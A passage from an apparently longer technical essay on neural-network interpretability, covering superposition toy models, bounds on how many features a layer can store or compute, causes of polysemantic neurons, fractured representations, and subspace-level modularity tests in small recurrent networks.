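The 120-degree arrangement was designed by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find such arrangements by itself. They generated inputs x with n features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the n numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, d, and then reconstruct them:

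h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between directions, and b is a list of biases. Training minimised the squared error of each feature, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the researchers chose:

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When all five features were always active, the trained network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

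Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two forces, which are easiest to see in a version without the ReLU. Its loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In the linear version overlap never pays, so the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions. With a ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing when only one feature is active, as in the 120-degree example.

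Positive overlaps are harder to remove. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is about 0.31, and each active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active. A negative bias can cancel this. If the network lengthens the directions so that each has a dot product of 1.45 with itself, and sets the bias to −0.45, a feature at strength 1 still has an output of 1, and its neighbours have outputs of 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 ≈ 0. But a feature at strength 0.5 has an output of only about 0.28, so the change that reduces interference also makes the outputs for weakly active features too low.

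The best arrangement changes suddenly as features become rarer. With two features and one dimension, a network can ignore either feature or store both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for each option and found that the loss curves cross, so the best option switches abruptly at that point. In another experiment, they started with five features arranged in a pentagon and made one rarer. The pentagon stretched at first. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution became two pairs of features in opposite directions, and the network dropped the rare feature.

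To see what happens with many features, they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated the fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. In the 120-degree example the fraction is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, because three features share two dimensions equally. In the trained networks the fractions clustered at values that match regular shapes, such as 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Different shapes often lay at right angles, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape.

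The exact shapes may not matter much for real networks. Elhage and colleagues themselves called some of this structure "too elegant to be true", and Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a different loss favours one large group of overlapping features over many small shapes. The broader pattern seems more robust. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, also distinguishes a phase without overlap, one where features overlap but some are still missing, and one where the network represents all of them.

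These layers have no privileged basis, so the shapes can lie at any angle to the neuron axes. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, they could see what individual neurons represented. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature as long as features were active at least half the time. When features were active roughly 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons each still represented one feature, and the other two shared three more. At 5% to 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. Superposition can therefore explain polysemantic neurons, although they also appear in layers that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

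### Why so many directions fit

High-dimensional spaces, unlike two-dimensional ones, have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a short proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose each of n directions is chosen by tossing a coin for each of d neurons to set its coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is an average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The chance that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if n² is less than e^(dμ²/2), the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is less than 1, and at least one outcome of the coin tosses has no such pair.

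A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for at least 22,000 directions if the maximum overlap is 0.2, which keeps every pair within 12 degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the dimensions to 2,000 squares that minimum, to more than 480 million.

Some overlap is unavoidable, though. Shi and colleagues cite the Welch bound, by which the largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). The 120-degree arrangement achieves this minimum, which is 1/2. When there are far more features than dimensions, the minimum is about 1/√d, or 0.03 for a layer with 1,000 dimensions.

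### How wide a layer must be to store features

Small overlaps can still add up if many features are active at once. If k features are active and each pair overlaps by at most μ, the interference on any reading can approach kμ. To keep the total below a tolerance ε, we need overlaps of about ε/k and therefore, by the coin-tossing argument, a width of order k² log n/ε².

Garg and colleagues proved that no other choice of directions does much better if one fixed linear readout has to work for every combination of k features. Any such layer needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k), and adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't help much. A slower, nonlinear readout that searches for the smallest set of features that fits the activations needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions.

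The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the interference pushes a reading the same way. Usually some of it cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that if the directions are random, a width of order k log n is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability on any given set of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap in how many active features the toy model's ReLU readout can correctly pick out. With suitable directions, it handles about d/log n on typical inputs, but only about √d in the worst case.

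In all these results, the required width grows only with the logarithm of n, so a layer can store exponentially many features in its width. The number that can be active at the same time is more tightly limited.

Garg and colleagues also showed that two features can be read separately even if their directions are far from perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1)/√2, 45 degrees away. A later layer can read "cat" with the weights (1, −1) and "happy" with the weights (0, √2), and neither reading picks up the other feature. Each readout has to be perpendicular to the other feature's direction, but the two directions can overlap. All the features can even point in nearly the same direction and still be read accurately, but this requires long direction or readout vectors, and long readouts also amplify noise. If all the vectors have lengths close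 to 1, different features must be nearly perpendicular. Large overlap between two directions therefore does not by itself show that a network cannot separate the concepts.

### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "a dog in the snow" from "dog" and "snow". If the inputs are 0 or 1, one neuron can do this by calculating ReLU(dog + snow − 1), which is 1 only if both are present. With a thousand features, using a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons.

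*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a way for concepts to share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only if at least two of its inputs are. A later layer detects a particular pair of inputs by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other inputs sometimes activate these neurons too, but the average is still accurate if few inputs are active at once. The later layer can therefore read "dog in the snow" separately from other pairs, even though it has no neuron of its own.

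According to Shi and colleagues, this takes roughly √n neurons, up to logarithmic factors, when the n inputs are themselves in superposition. Logarithmic factors can be large. When each input has its own neuron, the bound is proportional to log⁸ n, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The result shows how the required width grows with n, but it is little use for estimating the size of a practical network.

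Computing features also takes many more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) considered networks whose parameters can be set to compute any chosen list of n such pairs, in any order. There are n! possible orders, so the parameters must contain about n log n bits to specify one. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, d must be at least of order √(n log n). Ignoring constants, that is about 4,500 neurons for a million outputs, whereas storing a million features takes about 20. According to Shi and colleagues, the best known construction needs on the order of √n · log n neurons, slightly above the lower limit.

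Adler and Shavit's bound applies to a design that must handle every possible list, but a single specialised function can need fewer parameters. The bound is on parameters, so it doesn't contradict *The Ball and the Box* (2026), which is about how many features fit at a given width. *The Ball and the Box* finds that computing a conjunction directly needs no more capacity than recovering its inputs, provided the layer is wide enough compared with the number of active features. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. So even if a network's activations have room for exponentially many features, its weights can't hold exponentially many independently chosen mechanisms.

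Interference can also build up across layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two remedies from these constructions: alternating computation with error correction, or applying a threshold after each stage.

Whether training finds such solutions is less clear. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value of each input, which normally takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When features were rare, the networks shared neurons between them. Some neurons wrongly excited an unrelated output, while others inhibited it, and the final ReLU removed the negative remainder.

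Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a larger case, in which Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network's loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to an unintended linear mixing of the features in the training target, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the target without the mixing. With squared error, the network again handled half the features. When they penalised large errors more heavily, it learned to handle all of them, using five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for ten to twelve features.

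Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also took the activation pattern for one feature and moved it to the neurons for another. The strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. Although the features shared neurons, each had its own pattern, which determined the output.

### Evidence from real models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models to real networks. The most common argument for superposition in language models is indirect. Garg and colleagues note that a model needs a vast number of concepts to generate text, so it would seem to need more features than neurons. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how a model represents those concepts or how many are present in any one layer.

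Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention that the word vector for "tie" is close to a sum of vectors for its different meanings, including one related to clothing and one to competition results. This shows that several meanings can share a vector, but not that there are more meanings than dimensions.

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few items from a long learned list, which has far more items than the layer has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls this "direct empirical evidence for superposition". Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because researchers choose the length of the list before training. They cite the release notes for one large collection of sparse autoencoders, which warn that many items probably overlap and that a list of 30 million items would not show that there are 30 million features.

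Individual neurons also provide some evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a study of language models in which Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that responded to particular compound words and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound word, the summed activations of three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from other combinations of the same words. Superposition would produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to show that the layer represented more features than it had neurons.

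If networks use superposition, widening a layer should also reduce the loss due to interference. When a layer of width d is tightly packed with features, the average squared overlap between their directions is about 1/d, so this loss should fall in proportion to 1/d. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues tested this on openly available language models and found that the loss fell as 1/d^0.91, close to the prediction. Liu and colleagues measured overlap only in the last part of the model, which turns activations into words, and treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. The match makes superposition more credible but doesn't show that interference determines the loss.

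There is good evidence that concepts share neurons in real models, and that overlapping directions are a useful description of many activations. The claim that a particular layer holds more separately readable features than it has dimensions is still an inference. Demonstrating it would require identifying the features independently and then recovering more of them than the layer has dimensions.

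### Superposition is a theory about distinct features

If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, they are evidence that a network has separate concepts. Shi and colleagues define superposition as features having overlapping directions while a single decoder can still recover each feature's value. Both conditions require distinct features. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Anyone who infers from polysemantic neurons that a network has no discrete parts therefore needs another explanation for those neurons.

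Superposition doesn't prove that real networks have discrete features either. In the toy models, the researchers put the features into the data themselves. In a language model, they have to assume that a fixed list of features exists, and some of what the model represents may not fit such a list.

Where the assumption holds, superposition easily meets the 1990 argument's requirement that a part sometimes be inactive, because superposition works only if most features are inactive on most inputs. But a feature that is rarely active may not be able to stay inactive when it is relevant, the way one of Clouseau's beliefs could.

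The demand for clean removal is harder to meet. In the 120-degree example, we could delete a feature without harming the others by first checking whether it was active. We can't do this with weights, because they are the same on every input. If two features overlap, weights that serve one also affect the other, even when the two are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these spurious connections a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on a single input.

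## What else makes concepts share neurons?

Superposition can't explain every polysemantic neuron, because such neurons also appear in layers with more than enough neurons to give each concept its own. The cause of the mixing affects whether anyone could separate the concepts again. A change of coordinates is sometimes enough, but in other cases the layer no longer contains the separate concepts.

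A few neurons only appear to encode several concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* warns that a neuron that responds to both finance and rivers may be responding only to the word "bank". A measure that counts concepts per neuron would misclassify this as superposition.

### Layers without preferred axes

Suppose one layer computes h = Ax and the next computes y = Bh, with no nonlinear function in between. We can rotate the first layer's activations with any rotation matrix R and undo the rotation in the next layer:

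h′ = (RA)x

y = (BRᵀ)h′ = BRᵀRAx = BAx

The rotation R changes the activations of individual neurons but leaves the output the same for every input, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. If each concept had its own neuron before, a typical rotation makes every neuron respond to every concept.

Plain gradient descent does nothing to prevent this. If we rotate the starting weights in this way, every later training step rotates with them, since the gradient for RA is R times the gradient for A. The usual random starting weights are equally likely to have any orientation, so training is extremely unlikely to end with one concept per neuron. Many optimisers adjust the step size of each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry, so the axes of a real model may not be completely arbitrary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, makes the same point about layers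 that have exactly as many features as neurons. This is partly why Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition that refers to directions rather than neurons.

The next layer can also undo transformations that stretch or skew the space, and these change the angles between concepts. In our earlier example, a later layer could read "cat" and "happy" separately even though their directions were 45 degrees apart. A suitable stretch would make those directions perpendicular without changing what the network does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the idea that concepts are directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. The angle between two concepts is meaningful if only rotated versions of a layer count as the same, but not if stretched versions do too. Weight decay, a common training penalty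 on the sum of the squared weights, is one reason to count only rotated versions as the same, because rotations leave that sum unchanged and stretches usually don't.

A rotation can make concepts harder to tell apart if a ReLU acts on each neuron. In the two-neuron layer from the first section, an input with a = 0 and b = 1 gives activations of 0.71 and −0.71. A ReLU would turn the second into zero, and the readings for a and b would both become 0.5. A network that has to tell a from b would therefore do better with the concepts closer to the neuron axes.

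Mixing by rotation is reversible, since multiplying the rotated activations by Rᵀ restores the original ones. But R is hard to find because the network's outputs are the same for every R. A researcher therefore needs either labelled examples of the concepts or some assumption about how the concepts vary.

### Chance collisions

Two features can end up on the same neuron by accident, even when the neuron axes matter and there are plenty of neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* with a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, explains the mechanism.

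The network resembles the superposition toy model, but it has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n), and each training input contains only one feature. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute activations. A feature that uses one neuron at strength 1 therefore has a smaller penalty than one that uses two neurons at strength 0.71, which add up to 1.41.

Each feature starts with small random weights to all m neurons. The pressure to reproduce the input raises each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty lowers all of them by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and the others shrink. The threshold rises during training until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one with the largest weight at the start.

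Any two features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

n(n − 1)/(2m).

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about 5, even though at least 900 neurons have nothing to do.

Not all of these collisions last. If both features have positive weights to the shared neuron, each one wrongly triggers the other's output, so training shrinks one or both weights and at least one of the features has to use a different neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the final ReLU removes the interference, as in the superposition toy model, and the features can keep sharing the neuron. Half of all collisions have opposite signs, so we should expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, or 2.5 in the example. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 such neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a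 layer of 4,096. The trained networks followed this trend, with roughly the predicted numbers. Widening the layer is an inefficient remedy, because it would take more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

The result may depend on the training data. If two features with opposite signs occurred together, they would cancel and the network would miss both. A commenter on the preliminary report predicted that the polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and might disappear, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features seldom occur together, but agreed that the prediction was worth testing. They also acknowledged that the penalty on activations is uncommon in practice. The published paper adds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty. So chance can produce polysemantic neurons, but nobody knows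 what share of the polysemantic neurons in large models arise this way.

*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a way to separate such a pair of features after training: duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies and add a little noise to their incoming weights. The network is then trained for a few more steps, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. The researchers didn't try this. If the toy model is a good guide, each feature would settle on whichever copy has the larger weight for it, so the two features would separate only about half the time and the procedure might have to be repeated.

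In the toy model, the shared neuron's positive activations represent one feature and its negative activations represent the other, so we can also remove the first feature more simply by setting only the positive activations to zero. This wouldn't work for a neuron that ends in a ReLU, because its output is never negative. Other neurons would have to provide the context that distinguishes the two features.

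### Concepts that occur together

Most toy models of superposition use features that occur independently, which makes interference pure noise. In real text, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so a little interference between them could be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the autoencoder used by Elhage and colleagues on real word statistics. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each training example recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs.

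The autoencoder's output for word i is

ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where xᵢ is 1 if the word is present and wᵢ is its direction. The sum over the other words is the interference. To see how it can help, imagine two words that always appear together. The network could give each its own neuron with a weight of 1. It could also put both on a single neuron with weights of 1/√2. When the words appear, each output then gets 1/2 from its own word and 1/2 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. The squared weights sum to 2 in the first arrangement and to 1 in the second, so weight decay makes the shared neuron cheaper even if a second neuron is free.

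The saving can be much larger with more words. If the network filters out interference as noise, every direction needs a length of about 1, so 10,000 words need a total squared length of about 10,000. An arrangement that relies entirely on correlations needs a total equal to the number of dimensions in the layer, which might be only 1,000. But it reproduces the input exactly only if all the variation in the data fits into those dimensions, and the variation in real text only nearly fits. The trained networks therefore combined the two methods, placing related words in overlapping directions and using the ReLU and a negative bias to suppress most of the false alarms.

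For example, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the trained network arranged the twelve months in a circle. "Christmas" pointed towards the months it tends to appear with, so a text that mentions December raises the output for "Christmas". Listing all twelve months barely raises it, because their contributions almost cancel.

The network relies mostly on context to reconstruct rarer words. It hardly reproduced "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but in real passages it accounted for more than half of the variation in "Beatles" and in the surnames of the band's members. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles".

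The amount of sharing depends on the layer's width and on weight decay. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a layer with 200 dimensions. The clusters had faded by 800 dimensions but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. All of these networks had far fewer dimensions than words. In a separate experiment with 12 artificial features, the overlaps disappeared once the layer had 12 dimensions. The two-word example suggests that weight decay could keep strongly correlated concepts together even in a layer with room for both, but these experiments don't show this directly.

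Whether we can separate correlated concepts depends on how much signal each has of its own. A linear readout recovered the months almost perfectly, explaining 98% of the variation, even though none of them was perpendicular to all the others. "Beatles" is harder to separate because the layer has almost no signal specific to it. Deleting its direction would miss most of what the network uses to reproduce the word, and deleting all the evidence for it would damage the words around it. Training a wider network with less weight decay would produce a new network without separating the concepts in the old one.

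### Mixing that helps computation

Sometimes a network needs neurons that combine concepts. Neuroscientists usually call the brain's counterpart to polysemantic neurons "mixed selectivity", according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). The simplest example of why mixed responses can be useful is XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

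Let x and y be 0 or 1, and suppose a layer has one neuron for each. A linear readout calculates w₁x + w₂y + c and answers "true" if the result is positive. For XOR, it would need

w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0,

but also

c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, so no weights satisfy both. More neurons of the same kind wouldn't help, because any function of x alone takes only two values and is therefore a constant plus a multiple of x.

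A single mixed neuron, z = ReLU(x + y − 1), solves the problem. It works like the earlier neuron for "a dog in the snow", and XOR is then x + y − 2z. A linear readout can compute 14 of the 16 possible true-or-false functions of two inputs from x and y alone, and all 16 when z is added.

Mixing inputs lets a linear readout compute something new only if the mixing is nonlinear. A neuron that outputs x + y responds to both inputs, but the readout could already calculate that sum from x and y. Mixing by rotation is also linear, so it has the same limitation.

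In this layer, x and y still have their own neurons, so they are still separable despite the mixed neuron. We could also describe z as a neuron for the single concept "both are true", in which case it isn't polysemantic. But the network could compute XOR with only two neurons, x + y and z. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then produce identical activations, because the layer would only record how many inputs are true. No readout, however complicated, could recover x from it, so a researcher who wanted to delete x separately would have to do it in an earlier layer.

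Multiplication is similar. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a network can multiply two numbers with one neuron that squares their sum and another that squares their difference. Both neurons respond to both numbers, even though there are as many neurons as numbers. Swapping x and y changes neither activation, so the order of the numbers can't be recovered from this layer either.

Concepts may also share directions because a later layer has to compare them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of US cities to answer whether one was, for example, north-west of the other. The easiest way to do this is to subtract one city's coordinates from the other's. A linear probe trained on the activations for some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest very accurately. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those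 directions lowered it to 22%. The activations represent Seattle mostly by its coordinates, so it doesn't need a direction of its own, but the coordinates do have separate directions that can be removed.

### The path that training takes

Two networks can also give the same outputs but organise the computation differently because they were produced in different ways. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Researchers can also display any hidden neuron's activations as a picture, which makes these networks unusually easy to inspect.

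One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose the pictures they liked from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that drew those pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the Picbreeder networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple in a standard layered form. They then gave copies new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

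The Picbreeder and gradient-trained networks produce skulls that look identical, but their internal representations differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Changing one weight alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, many hidden neurons show irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull, and the two sides match only in the final output. Changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. In the Picbreeder apple, one weight swings the stem without altering the rest. In the gradient-trained apple, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem.

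Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network encodes a single regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent, such as the apple's size and its stem, change together. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation". They claim only that gradient descent tends to produce the fractured kind when it trains a network towards one fixed target.

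Their explanation is that the order of learning matters. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimised directly for the skull image and never needed to encode the symmetry separately. In an earlier experiment, the same evolutionary algorithm was given finished Picbreeder images as targets and produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that the open-ended search matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. The architecture matters too, since *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions for such images only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

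Kumar and colleagues tested whether the fractured skull was simply a unified one in rotated coordinates. They looked for better axes using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The patterns became slightly more orderly, but they were still far from those of the Picbreeder skull. They also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any choice of axes. The Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways, while the fractured one became distorted. This is good evidence that the gradient-trained network is more fragile and that the difference is more than a rotation. It doesn't rule out a direction that controls the mouth by itself, because a random direction would be very unlikely to hit it.

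Another, simpler reason the network has no separate mouth is that it was trained on one picture, in which the mouth never changes. Nothing in the task distinguished the mouth from the pixels around it, whereas Picbreeder users had been choosing among variations for many generations. A network trained on thousands of different skulls might learn to represent the mouth as a unit, a possibility that Kumar and colleagues raise and leave to future work.

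### Do large models have fractured concepts?

Results from single pictures may not carry over to language models, which train on an enormous range of examples. Kumar and colleagues' evidence for large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. A later image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. We would expect these failures if a model had separate procedures for what should be one skill. But each test had only three trials, and there are other explanations, such as unfamiliar wording or a shortage of pictures of apes' hands.

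GPT-4 got the animal sum right. Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have learned one general way to add, or enough separate tricks to cover the common cases. So neither success nor occasional failure can settle which it learned. Studies of models' internal workings are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding that the Othello network described earlier tracked the board with many narrow rules, and work on language models that do arithmetic with a collection of rough shortcuts.

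Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, describe the evidence as mixed. Other researchers have found smooth, regular structures in language models for counting, colours and days of the week, which suggests that some concepts are well organised. But GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data are scarce. The skull, an extreme case of scarce data, fits this idea, but they don't test the idea in large models.

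It's also unclear how fracture relates to polysemantic neurons. Kumar and colleagues think fracture probably causes superposition and polysemantic neurons. Sheppard and colleagues explicitly avoid this claim, with good reason. A rotation can make every neuron polysemantic without splitting any concept into pieces, and a network could in principle have many redundant copies of a concept, each with its own neuron.

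### Training for more regular representations

If the path of training causes fracture, one remedy is to change that path. Sheppard and colleagues added a second network, called a unified factored organizer, to ordinary gradient descent. It compresses the main network's activations into as few as two numbers, then reconstructs the activations from those numbers. The main network's training loss is its error on the task plus a penalty for activations that the second network reconstructs badly. They normalise the activations first, so that shrinking them all doesn't reduce the penalty. They also train the second network only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to reproduce the irregular patterns, and the penalty would do less to change them.

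On the Picbreeder butterfly, this produced hidden neurons with more symmetric patterns than ordinary training did, though not from every random start. The networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. (For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1.) They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. Such networks often learn the training problems quickly but fail the test problems for a long time before suddenly generalising, which researchers call "grokking". With weight decay alone, the median network reached 99% accuracy on the test problems after 98,000 steps. Adding the best version of the new penalty, which acts on the weights the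 transformer uses to combine information from different positions, reduced the median to 8,000 steps, about a twelfth as many, and all eight runs succeeded. Without weight decay, the penalty reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but only six of eight runs generalised within the limit of four million steps.

Some of the benefit may come from compression in general and not from anything the second network learns. In some versions of the experiment, a second network with fixed random weights also made the transformer generalise two to three times sooner. This speedup is also measured in training steps, and each step takes more computation with a second network. More importantly for modularity, Sheppard and colleagues didn't remove parts of the transformer to see whether its functions had become separable. Faster generalisation suggests that the transformer found a general method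 sooner, but that method could still share all of its neurons with other functions.

Fracture is probably the hardest kind of mixing to undo in a finished network. If a concept exists in several disconnected copies, no rotation will bring them together. Removing the concept would require finding every copy, since deleting one leaves the others working, and each may be entangled with something different. Kumar and colleagues mention pruning surplus neurons and retraining as a possible repair, but they didn't try it. The penalty that Sheppard and colleagues tested acts from near the start of training, so it may prevent fracture but not repair it afterwards.

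## Can a concept that shares neurons still have a subspace of its own?

If a rotation has mixed two concepts, the reverse rotation gives each its own axis again. We knew which rotation to use in the two-neuron layer, but with a trained network, researchers have to search for a suitable change of coordinates and then check that the parts it reveals affect the network's behaviour. Saha and colleagues did this in small networks trained on cognitive tasks. They also searched image and language models, but tested those results less directly.

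### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activations, h, by a square matrix Q and divide the new coordinates into three blocks:

Qh = (z₁, z₂, z₃)

The first block is for function A, the second is for function B, and the third, the residual, keeps everything else. To delete function A, they set z₁ to zero and multiply by Q⁻¹, which turns the result back into ordinary activations. They distinguish three levels of modularity by the kind of matrix they allow:

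- At the unit level, Q can only reorder the neurons (a permutation), so each block is a set of neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the space. Each block is then a subspace that may involve every neuron, and the blocks are at right angles to each other.
- At the linear level, Q can also stretch and skew the space, so the blocks can meet at other angles. Q must be invertible, with a bound on its condition number, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch. Without a bound, Q could blow up tiny differences between activations.

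The levels are nested, so a network that is modular at the unit level is also modular at the other two.

For networks with explicit tasks, the training program adjusts Q together with two linear readouts. One must perform task A using only z₁, and the other must perform task B using only z₂. This rewards each block for containing enough information about its own task but doesn't penalise it for also containing information about the other. Ablation therefore tests for a separation that training didn't directly reward. The ablation score is the double dissociation index from the first section, which is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended drop.

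### Tasks in recurrent networks

The clearest results come from recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks that Yang and colleagues used in 2019. Saha and colleagues focused on two tasks with little in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

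Some of the networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes every activation into the range from −1 to 1. In the softplus network, the activity of 74% of neurons varied mostly with one of the two tasks, against 30% in the tanh network. Yang and colleagues had found no clear clusters of specialised neurons in tanh networks. The ablations gave these indices:

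| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The neuron-level figures come from ranking neurons by how much they varied with each task. A learned permutation raised the tanh index only to 0.08. A rotation separates the two tasks in the tanh network to a considerable degree, though anyone who tested the network by deleting neurons would conclude that they were inseparable. The activation function seems to affect how a network arranges its tasks. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* also reports that tanh networks represent tasks differently from ReLU and sigmoid networks.

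The softplus index is slightly lower for the linear map than for the rotation, although every rotation is also an allowed linear map. The search evidently doesn't always find the best Q, so a low index is weaker evidence than a high one.

In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that told them which to report. There were two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. After learning a linear map, Saha and colleagues deleted each block in turn:

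| Deleted part | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

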